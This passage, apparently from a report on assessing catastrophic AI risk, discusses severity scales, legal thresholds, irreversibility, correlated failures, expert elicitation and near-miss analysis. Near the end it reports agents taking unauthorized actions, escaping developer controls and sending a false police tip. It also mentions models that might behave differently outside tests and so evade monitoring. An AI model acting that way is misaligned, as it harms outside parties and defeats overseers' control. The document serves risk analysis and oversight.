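Saturation also distorts the choice of safeguards. Suppose a chemical company can afford either an emergency shutdown system, which would cut deaths in its worst accident from a million to a thousand, or a machine guard, which would reduce the harm from another accident from a death to broken fingers. The machine guard lowers an impact rating from High to Moderate. The shutdown system would save 999,000 people if the accident happened, but the rating stays at Very high. If the two accidents are about equally likely, the shutdown system is the better choice, but a manager who wants to improve the ratings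 in the register will buy the machine guard.

### Where "catastrophic" begins

In SP 800-30 the word "catastrophic" can apply to one death. Legislators and AI researchers start much higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, defines catastrophic risk in almost the same way. An earlier version of the RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 people, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).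 New York halved that number while bringing its law closer to California's, which suggests that consistency mattered at least as much as the exact figure.

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) loosely define a catastrophic risk as one of widespread harm "such as several million fatalities" or severe disruption to the global order. Chin (2025) adopts the same definition in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Koessler and Schuett also strongly recommend risk matrices to companies trying to build human-level AI, so those companies would need a severity scale that extends to millions of deaths.

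| Source | Cutoff | Smallest number of deaths that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-30, High impact | Loss of life, among other examples | 1 |
| Gipiškis and colleagues, severity 5 | One death or $10 million | 1 |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | 51 |
| RAISE Act, original version | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | 100 |
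| Koessler and Schuett; Chin | For example, several million deaths | About 3,000,000 |

If "several million" means three million, the researchers' cutoff is nearly 60,000 times the legal one. Human extinction would be more than 2,000 times the researchers' cutoff. Two people can agree that a risk is catastrophic while imagining harms of very different sizes, so an executive who sees "catastrophic" in a risk register needs to know whose definition the assessor used.

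The legal definitions also restrict the kind of event. The harm has to come from a single incident in which a model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

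A medical chatbot whose bad advice killed 10,000 people one at a time would probably fall outside this definition, since no single incident would kill more than 50. A narrow definition may suit legislators, who had to decide which risks developers must assess and report. But a company that used it as the top level of its own severity scale would leave the chatbot's deaths out of that level and give 51 deaths the same rating as 51 million.

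### Factors added to the NIST scale

*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) adapts the SP 800-30 impact scale for AI. It keeps the five levels and nearly all of NIST's wording, but expands the High level with a list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society.

| Added factor | What it catches |
|---|---|
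| Correlated robustness failures, or other systemic risks, across high-stakes areas such as critical infrastructure | A weakness in one model that disrupts hospitals, power grids and banks together |
| Other systemic impacts that can accumulate, accrue, correlate or compound across society | Harm that looks minor or unlikely in any one case, such as the same bias affecting a large share of the population |
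| Many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one | Harm that an assessment of the planned product would miss, including from systems that could speed up the improvement of advanced AI itself |
| Large harms from mis-specified goals | A system that does well at the wrong target, such as one that recommends extremist videos because they keep people watching |

The four verbs in the second row come from earlier work on systemic risk, which Barrett and colleagues summarize in a note. *Accumulated* harm is many small harms that add up over time. *Accrued* risk comes from a severe event that is unlikely in the short term but fairly likely over a longer period. *Correlated* harm arises when many users or copies of a system make the same decisions, and testing one copy may not reveal it. *Compounding* harm appears only when something else also goes wrong or unexpected conditions arise.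 The note also describes *latent* harm, which is small or absent at release but emerges as uses, conditions or capabilities change.

The list helps with a mistake that is easy to make on the NIST scale: rating a harm by its effect in a single case. Suppose a shopping assistant costs each of its 100 million users $20 a year in bad purchases. The total is $2 billion a year, but someone who considered only one user's loss could rate the impact as low, because NIST gives "minor financial loss" as an example of low impact.

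The scale still ends at Very high, so the list does not prevent saturation. An assessor who notices one of the factors may raise a rating from Low to High, but a harm to thousands of people and a harm to billions can still receive the same rating.

The factors also don't distinguish well between advanced models. Barrett and colleagues included BERT and GPT-3, language models from 2018 and 2020, among the systems with substantial potential for systemic impacts. A company that makes only general-purpose models could therefore rate all of them High. Those ratings may be correct, but they don't help the company decide which model to worry about first. Barrett and colleagues do let organizations use numerical estimates of harm instead of the worded levels, which would deal with both problems where someone can produce the estimates.

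### Harm that nobody can undo

A harm can be small but permanent, or large but temporary. If a storage company deletes the only copy of a family's photographs, nobody can recover them. A day without card payments would cost a country far more, but shops can take cards again the next morning. A scale based on size reasonably rates the payment failure higher, but the rating does not show which harm is permanent.

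NIST covers permanence only in part. Its examples of harm include an inability to restore an organization's functions, and its High level mentions the duration of a disruption. But a long outage and a permanent loss can both be High. Chin notes that earlier researchers listed reversibility as a dimension of harm, although it is not one of the seven dimensions Chin uses. The OCC's tiering method includes reversibility.

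Permanence matters even to someone who is not averse to risk. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in a 1974 paper about developing natural areas that nobody could later restore. If people expect to learn more, keeping a choice open has value because they can act on what they learn. They lose this *option value* when they do something irreversible.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of an AI model, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can copy published weights, so the company can't take them back. Publishing now would bring $4 million in benefits this year. Next year there is an 80 percent chance that the model proves harmless and brings another $20 million, and a 20 percent chance that criminals learn to exploit it and it does $50 million more harm than good. The company will know which by the start of next year. The figures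 below are in millions of dollars and include harm to other people.

| Choice | This year | Next year if harmless (80%) | Next year if harmful (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 4 | 20 | −50 | 10 |
| Publish next year regardless | 0 | 20 | −50 | 6 |
| Wait, then publish only if harmless | 0 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Publish now, if recall were possible | 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If the company ignores what it will learn, it values publishing now at $10 million and waiting at $6 million, so it publishes now. Waiting for the answer is actually worth $16 million, because the company gives up $4 million this year to avoid a 20 percent chance of losing $50 million. If it could recall the weights, publishing now would be the best choice, worth $20 million. The ability to undo the release is therefore worth the $4 million difference, which a register omits if it records only a possible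 loss of $50 million.

The argument for waiting depends on the company learning something in time. If it would know no more next year, waiting would cost it $4 million and gain it nothing. Even if it did learn more, publishing now would be better if this year's benefit were above $10 million. Delay can also cause permanent harm, for example if a patient dies before a useful medical model comes out.

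### A small chance, year after year

Most likelihood ratings cover a limited period, often a year, but people may face the same risk for much longer. If an event has a constant, independent 0.5 percent chance each year, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 percent. Yet its likelihood is "very low" in each of those years on SP 800-30's scale for accidents. Barrett and colleagues call this build-up of risk over time accrued risk.

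A 39 percent chance of a loss may be tolerable if people can recover from it. A city that expects a bad flood at some point in the century can pay for repairs with what it earns in dry years. But if a disaster kills everyone in a country, no one is left to rebuild, and the loss includes whatever the country gained in earlier years.

Averages hide the effect of permanent losses. Suppose each of many separate investment funds has a 0.5 percent chance each year of losing everything for good, and otherwise grows by 10 percent. The average growth rate is 9.45 percent a year, but after a century about 39 percent of the funds are worth nothing, and the gains in the others don't help the people who invested in the failed ones. Humanity is like an investor with only one fund, with no gains elsewhere to offset a permanent loss.

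The total depends heavily on the assumption that the yearly chance stays constant. If the yearly chance started at 0.5 percent and halved every ten years, the total over the century would be about 9.5 percent. An assessor of permanent harm therefore needs to know how long the exposure will last and whether the yearly chance is falling. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether an assessment would change if it covered a period longer than the next year.

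### One model, many users

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run their own scheduling software, and each system has an independent 1 percent chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, 10 hospitals have a failure each year, and the number exceeds 25 less than once in 10,000 years. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same AI model, which has a 1 percent chance each year of failing everywhere at once. The average is still 10 failures a year, but now one year in a hundred, on average, has 1,000 failures and the rest have none.

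Each hospital's risk register could list the same 1 percent chance of losing its scheduling, whether hospitals lose it independently or all together. No hospital has a reason to add a row for all of them losing it at once, although that would do the most damage. Neighboring hospitals can take some of the patients when 10 hospitals fail but not when all 1,000 do, so the harm from losing all 1,000 is probably much more than 100 times as large.

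Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people, which is the correlated bias on Barrett and colleagues' list. For example, a hiring tool might wrongly reject 1 percent of qualified applicants. If each employer's tool makes its errors independently, a qualified applicant for 20 jobs has almost no chance of being wrongly rejected from all of them. If every employer uses the same model and it always makes the same errors, 1 percent of qualified applicants can't get any of the jobs. The tool would test as 99 percent accurate in both cases.

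An assessor can also make a large risk look small by dividing it up. Suppose a team identifies ten independent ways in which its model could cause a mass-casualty event, each with a 0.8 percent chance. Each would go in the lowest likelihood level, "under 1 percent", on the scale of Gipiškis and colleagues. But the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.992^10, or about 7.7 percent. A single row for "the model causes a mass-casualty event" would therefore have been well above the lowest level.

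This can happen without dishonesty, because a conscientious team will often find more pathways than a careless one and so have more rows with lower ratings. One remedy is to rate the outcome and list the pathways beneath it, with an estimate for each.

The pathways may share causes, so the team can't always assume they are independent. Without that assumption, the chance of at least one event lies between 0.8 percent, if all ten always happen together, and 8 percent, if no two ever do. A shared cause therefore makes it less likely that any event happens, but more likely that several happen together. A team that recorded only the chance of at least one event would see the risk fall and overlook the greater harm several events could cause together.

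### Whose loss counts

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company with $5 billion in assets runs a 1 percent yearly risk of an accident that would do $100 billion in damage to other people. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $50 million a year, and that limit would be the same if the accident did $100 trillion in damage. A safeguard that prevented the accident for $200 million a year would therefore be worth the money for society but not for the company.

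An *enterprise view* of risk starts from the organization's own goals. In the October 2026 draft guide on technology risk, Witte wants organizations to assess these risks in the context of their "broader mission and business objectives". An earlier NIST report on risk registers bases scenarios on how threats could affect enterprise assets. This approach makes sense for a company trying to protect itself, but most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall outside the company.

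The AI RMF has a wider list of who might be harmed. Under Map 1.1, which Barrett and colleagues quote, organizations consider impacts on "individuals, communities, organizations, society, and the planet". A company that follows both documents could record two severities for each risk, one for itself and one for everybody else. If it records only the severity for itself, its executives could see a public disaster only as an estimate of legal costs and lost sales.

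Barrett and colleagues argue that companies benefit from assessing harm to society, because such harm can also damage their reputation, reduce their sales and make them liable. This argument works well for moderately large harms but gets weaker as the harm grows, since a bankrupt company has no more sales to lose. Fines under the RAISE Act don't solve this problem, because they apply to failures such as not publishing a safety framework and are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

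Chin distinguishes harm that stays mainly with the people involved in an activity from harm that spills over to others. The distinction is useful but hard to apply. For example, Chin classifies the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as staying with those involved, although most victims of a released pathogen would have no connection to the AI model or the attack.

The New York State Legislature excluded any fall in the value of equity from the $1 billion in property damage that can make an incident catastrophic, which is nearly the opposite of an enterprise view. A collapse in an AI developer's share price might be the worst event on the developer's own risk register, but it would not make an incident catastrophic under the law.

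### The objection from false precision

One could object that extra levels at the top of a severity scale would give false precision, because nobody knows whether an unprecedented AI accident would kill ten thousand people or ten million. NIST's caution about imprecise assessments supports this objection.

Tenfold levels don't require much precision. On the logarithmic scale described earlier, where a million deaths is level 7, an assessor who can't choose between ten thousand and ten million deaths can enter "5 to 8", which is more informative than "Very high". The NIST scale already allows false precision. The top level of its hundred-point version runs from 96 to 100, with no explanation of how a 97 differs from a 99.

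If ten thousand deaths and ten million deaths are equally likely, the average is about five million, half the upper figure. An assessor who picked the middle of the severity range, level 6 or 7, could understate the expected harm by a factor of ten or more.

The objection is more persuasive for speculative worst cases. Human extinction would be level 10 on this scale and an accident that killed a thousand people would be level 4, so an assessor who ranks by expected deaths will put extinction first unless it is roughly a million times less likely than the accident. Almost anyone can describe a way for AI to cause extinction, but few people can show that its probability is one in a billion rather than one in a thousand. With a longer severity scale, the ranking may depend almost entirely on that estimate. Merging the top levels would make the estimate matter less, but only by treating extinction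 as no worse than a much smaller disaster.

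## Estimating the likelihood of events that have never happened

Whether extinction ranks above an accident that kills a thousand people depends on how likely each is. For most risks, an assessor can estimate the probability by counting past cases. A café owner whose refrigerator has broken down twice in ten years, for example, can start from 20 percent a year. AI catastrophes on the scale discussed here have never happened, so assessors have to rely on that fact itself, arguments about how the systems work, expert opinion, and near misses.

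### What a clean record proves

Suppose 1,000 AI systems each run independently for a year and none causes a catastrophe. If each had a yearly chance p of causing one, the chance of seeing no catastrophes would be (1 − p)^1000. That is about 5 percent when p is 0.3 percent, and less when p is higher. The record therefore excludes, at 95 percent confidence, yearly rates above about 0.3 percent. This is an example of the *rule of three*, which says that after n independent trials without an event, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

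A limit of 0.3 percent is not reassuring, because at that rate another 1,000 system-years would bring three catastrophes on average. To rule out rates above one in a million, the company would need three million system-years without a catastrophe.

Rating scales make a short record look more reassuring than it is. Thirty system-years without an event are enough to exclude rates above once in ten years, and so to support a rating of "very low" on SP 800-30's scale for accidents. About 300 are enough to support the lowest level, under 1 percent, on the scale of Gipiškis and colleagues.

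The systems also have to be independent, and 1,000 copies of one model are not. If they share a flaw that appears only under unusual conditions, they will all get through a quiet year together, and the year counts as something closer to one observation than to 1,000. For a catastrophe that would strike the whole world, there is only one world to observe. AI chatbots have been in wide public use for about four years. Four clean years exclude, at 95 percent confidence, only yearly rates above about 53 percent. (The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), since 3/n is a poor approximation when n is small.)

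People who want an estimate rather than an upper limit sometimes use a rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n trials without an event, the rule puts the chance that it happens on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). This is about 0.1 percent after 1,000 system-years without the event and 17 percent after four years without it. But Laplace assumed that every rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally plausible beforehand, and with only four years of data, the 17 percent comes mostly from that assumption.

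### When next year's system is different

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but developers release more capable models every year, and a more capable model may be more dangerous.

Suppose the 1,000 clean system-years came from 250 systems a year over four years, with a new model each year. If the rate triples with each model, the four years are equivalent to 250 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) = 10,000 system-years at the first model's rate. The upper bound on the first model's rate is then 0.03 percent, but the bound for the fifth model is 81 times that, or about 2.4 percent.

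| How the yearly rate changes with each new model | Highest rate the record allows for next year's model |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.3% |
| Triples | 2.4% |
| Rises tenfold | 11% |

The assessor doesn't know which row applies, and the record can't settle it, because zero catastrophes are compatible with all three.

Even the table is optimistic, because it assumes that the early models could have caused the catastrophe. When a new model can do something that its predecessors couldn't, their record is not evidence about harms that need the new ability. For example, if earlier models were unable to break into other companies' computers, the fact that they never did so doesn't show that a model with that ability is safe. The old record is more useful for a minor update, where the assessor can at least argue that little has changed.

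### When the safety argument might be wrong

Without a useful record of past events, engineers can argue from how a system works, and such arguments can produce extremely small probabilities. When CERN was preparing its Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40.

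Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why nobody should take such a number at face value. It is the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. The safety argument supplies only P(X | A).

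Suppose a developer argues that the risk from its model is one in a billion, but there is a 0.1 percent chance that the argument has a serious flaw and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. The first term of the equation is about 0.000000001 and the second is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, so the total risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the developer's figure. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the expected deaths rise from 8 to about 80,000.

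The second term sets a minimum for the total. Even if the developer refined its argument until the claimed risk was one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in 100,000. The same holds if the developer claims the catastrophe is impossible, which only makes the first term zero. For ordinary risks the correction is trivial, since 0.001 percentage points hardly matter to an estimate of 10 percent.

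To gauge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of biomedical papers. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top ones do. The true rate of serious flaws should be higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations.

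An argument can fail in its calculations, in its model of the particular situation or in the theory behind the model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that a nuclear test called Castle Bravo would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before physicists knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. Checking only the calculations would have caught the first of these mistakes but not the other two.

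There are good objections to the floor. One is that a flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than claimed. That is right for a claimed risk of 30 percent, but almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher. Another is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to. They also consider the chance that their own method is wrong. Even if that chance were 90 percent, an estimate of one in a billion that the method raised to one in a million would still end up at about one in ten million.

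The weak point is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that it is the hardest term to estimate, and a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. In their main example, physicists had defended an earlier American collider partly on the grounds that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and the Earth is still here. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. But when they corrected the flaw, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the bound of about two in a billion from an influential earlier analysis.

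The floor therefore means that a developer who claims a tiny risk also has to defend estimates of how reliable the argument is and how likely a catastrophe would be if it failed, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely.

A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. If two independent arguments each have a 0.1 percent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are seriously flawed is one in a million, and the floor in the example falls to one in 100 million. Independent arguments are hard to find for AI. A developer might argue that its model has no dangerous goals and that its monitoring would catch the model acting on them if it did. If both claims are based on how the model behaved in tests, different behavior outside tests would invalidate both.

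### A panel of 272 experts

When assessors cannot settle a probability from records or arguments, they can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest attempt to do so across many kinds of AI risk. The attempt was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

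The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They considered 24 kinds of risk, from toxic content to misaligned AI, but each expert estimated the severity only of risks within their own expertise. For each one, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, including these two:

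| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

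Harm to privacy, democracy or the environment could also reach level 5, for example through a total surveillance state. The financial column has a gap, so a $50 billion loss belongs to no level. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already cost more than $10 billion each year.

The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, organizations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. For business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, the average estimate stayed above 10 percent for five of them and was at least 5 percent for all 24.

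These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (AI "races") | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
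| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost the same mean severity, but the panel put the chance of catastrophe more than 50% higher for dangerous capabilities. The intervals overlap a little, so the true gap between the panel's averages may be smaller.

A mean can do this because very different spreads of probability produce the same one. Here are two invented risks:

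| Level | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 0% | 10% |
| 2. Minor | 10% | 15% |
| 3. Substantial | 50% | 25% |
| 4. Severe | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Catastrophic | 10% | 25% |
| **Mean severity** | **3.4** | **3.4** |

Risk B is two and a half times as likely to be catastrophic, but it is also more likely to have little impact, and these differences cancel out in the mean. Taking the mean treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor, which repeats the mistake of doing arithmetic with ordinal labels.

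NIST's likelihood scale obscures the panel's concern even more. A 21.5 percent chance over five years is about 4.7 percent a year if the yearly chance is constant. SP 800-30's scale for accidents rates this as "very low" because it is less than once in ten years. An assessor could accept the panel's most alarming estimate, enter it correctly, and still get a risk of "Low" from the grid.

### How far to trust the panel

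Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of the experts' beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. They chose people for their knowledge of AI risks, and such people may not be good at forecasting. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Experts may also worry most about the risks they study. Only 34 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, which was one of the five risks that stayed above 10 percent with mitigations.

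The format may also have raised the estimates. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes tend to put some in each. Five points in the last box looks small, but it means a one-in-twenty chance of a catastrophe. This might partly explain why no risk on the list fell below 5 percent.

The comparison between scenarios is also imprecise. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, so one expert may have imagined mandatory licensing and another a few voluntary audits. The panel expected such measures to cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 10 percentage points, to 7 percent, but readers can't tell which measures would produce that reduction.

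We also can't combine the 18 risks into a single figure, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon belongs to at least two of them.

Forecasting tournaments, in which participants estimate probabilities and exchange arguments, have produced far lower numbers. Some participants are "superforecasters" with a strong record on earlier questions. Saeri and colleagues report that tournament participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, but under a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths rather than the Delphi panel's one million.

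Different definitions of disaster could explain the gap between the panel's estimate and the tournaments'. If each doubling of the death toll halves the chance, a disaster with 800 million deaths would be 800 times less likely than one with a million, and the panel's 21.5 percent would become about 0.03 percent, which is within the tournaments' range. This is only an illustration, because many experts may have had a $100 billion loss in mind rather than a million deaths.

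Research on long-range forecasting, which Saeri and colleagues cite, has found that experts in a field often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. That doesn't prove the experts wrong, because superforecasters earn the title on questions that get answered within a few years, such as elections, and nobody has a record of forecasting unprecedented catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but the platform question they cite concerns 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, and that death threshold is much lower than theirs.

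### Whether "low-probability" is a fair label

People often call AI catastrophe a low-probability, high-impact risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public should assess such risks, rejects the "low-probability" label, arguing that the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". This matters for the objection known as *Pascal's mugging*, which is that if a tiny chance of a big enough disaster always justified action, anyone could extract anything from us by describing a big enough disaster. The objection has force when the chance is one in a trillion, but much less when it is one in ten, a level at which people routinely buy insurance.

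Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe may be wrong, whether they are high or low. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch in 1986 without any large statistical trials to draw on. Their managers still had to choose between launching and delaying, on the basis of contested expert judgment.

Whether an AI catastrophe is a low-probability event depends on how it is defined. According to the tournaments, a disaster that kills 800 million people by 2030 is unlikely enough to qualify, but according to the Delphi panel, a million deaths or a $100 billion loss within five years is not. A risk register entry labeled "low-probability catastrophe" is therefore ambiguous unless it includes a cutoff, a period and a source.

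### Near misses

The rule of three leaves out some of the information in a clean record. If two reactors had both run for decades without a meltdown, but one had several near misses and the other had none, nobody would call them equally safe.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has turned this intuition into a method called *accident sequence precursor* analysis. Suppose a storm cuts off a reactor's outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start, but the other works and nothing else goes wrong. Analysts take the storm and the failed generator as given and calculate the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed, damaging the reactor core. The commission counts the event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

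Adding up the chances that each precursor would have led to an accident, then dividing by the years of operation, gives a rough accident rate. Suppose reactors have run for a total of 1,000 years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, the rate could be anything up to 0.3 percent a year. If there were 20 precursors with an average chance of one in 1,000, the estimate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 50,000 a year. If the average chance was instead one in ten, the estimate is one in 500 a year, and the operators were lucky to have the same record of no meltdowns.

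AI developers now have plenty of incidents to use in such an analysis. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security executive's opinion piece in TechRadar, counts roughly 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026 of agents taking unauthorized actions during training or evaluation. The executive's own tally of laboratory reports and other documented cases exceeds 80. About half of the incidents affected an outside party, including the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal. The executive's company sells security services and so has some interest in a high count, but even the lower figure gives developers a substantial number of cases to analyze.

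None of these incidents came near the Delphi panel's threshold for catastrophe. But agents have repeatedly escaped their developers' controls, which is a step in many catastrophic scenarios.

A count of incidents doesn't give the likelihood of a catastrophe. If each of 80 incidents had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 0.8 percent, but if each had a one in ten million chance, it would be about 0.0008 percent. A nuclear analyst can calculate the chance that a power cut leads to a meltdown because engineers know which pumps and generators would have to fail. For AI, there is no agreed list of such barriers, let alone their failure rates, so an assessor would need a causal model of how an incident could grow into a catastrophe.

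A rise in the count is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect closer monitoring by laboratories, more agents or more dangerous ones. The share of incidents that reached outsiders is probably too high, because an incident with an outside victim is harder to miss or keep quiet. Some incidents surface late, and some perhaps never do. According to TechRadar, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days.

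On October 16, 2026, the US standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published guidance that could make such records more useful. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. A *near-miss* is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. The agencies want developers to set criteria and severity scores for both. According to National Law Review, they also encourage developers to share information on incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA.

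The definitions leave out some events that matter for catastrophic risk. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it doesn't count as the primary cause of a control incident. A near-miss under these definitions is an event that almost became a control incident, which may itself be many steps from a catastrophe.

How to score severity is still an open question, which NIST, NSA and CISA list among the areas for future work. They mention the agent's actions and the degree of impact on systems as factors. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides loss of control into three degrees. The lowest, *deviation*, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but fall below the economic threshold US agencies use for national-level events. Most of the 2026 incidents would probably be deviations, so the scale would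 do little to distinguish between them.

A score based on actual harm would also leave out how close an event came to something far worse, which is what makes near misses informative. Suppose one agent sends 500 spam emails before its operator notices, while another gains full control of a hospital's network and stops only because its session times out. The spam did more harm, but the hospital incident is more worrying. Developers could record two scores, one for the harm done and one for how much still stood in the way of far greater harm.

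### Recording what nobody knows

An assessor who has worked through all this evidence may still be unable to choose between one in 50 and one in 100,000. A standard matrix forces a choice, and the usual one is "very low". There are better ways to fill in the form. Here are three invented entries that an ordinary matrix would rate the same:

| Risk | Likelihood on an ordinary matrix | Range for the yearly chance | Strength of knowledge |
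|---|---|---|---|
| Two backup disks fail on the same day | Very low | 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 40,000 | Strong |
| An agent with payment access drains customers' accounts | Very low | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 | Weak |
| A model still in training helps someone make a pathogen | Very low | Not assessed | Not assessed |

A *range* keeps the uncertainty visible, although its midpoint can badly understate the expected loss, as with ranges of severity. The assessor should also state what the range represents. The Delphi panel's interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, describes uncertainty about the panel's average. Individual experts disagreed far more than this interval suggests, and Saeri and colleagues found that they disagreed most about how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes. Copying the interval into a risk register without explanation would make the experts look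 much more certain than they are.

A *strength-of-knowledge rating* describes the evidence behind a probability separately from the probability itself. The risk researcher Terje Aven has argued for such ratings. In the version he developed with Roger Flage, knowledge is strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there are plenty of reliable data, experts agree and the process is well understood. It is weak if one or more of these conditions clearly fails. All four conditions hold for the chance of a royal flush, but at least the data and agreement conditions fail for the chance that an AI agent causes a catastrophe.

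Such a rating lets a manager accept a one in 50,000 chance of disk failure when it is strong, and gives a reason to investigate further when it is weak. The rating is less helpful for comparing catastrophic AI risks with one another, since nearly all of them would be rated weak. It is also ordinal, so multiplying it into a risk score would cause the same problem as multiplying labels.

Some risks should be entered in the register as *not assessed*. Without that option, people have to rate every unmeasured risk as high or low, which NIST warns against. Under the agencies' October guidance, as National Law Review summarizes it, a training run should start only when the organization's leaders are satisfied with the risk. They can't judge that if "low" might mean either that somebody studied the risk and found it small or that nobody studied it.

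People can use "not assessed" to put off awkward risks. A spreadsheet may sort blank cells to the bottom, and a template that counts them as zero will give the risk a score of zero. Each "not assessed" entry therefore needs a named person responsible for the assessment and a deadline. If the harm would be severe, the entry also needs a limit on what the organization may do in the meantime, such as not releasing the model until the risk is assessed.

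## Building a likelihood estimate from a causal model

Someone who has to replace "not assessed" with a number may have no record of the event but still know something about the steps that would lead to it. In *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), analysts use that knowledge to break a disaster into smaller events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates.

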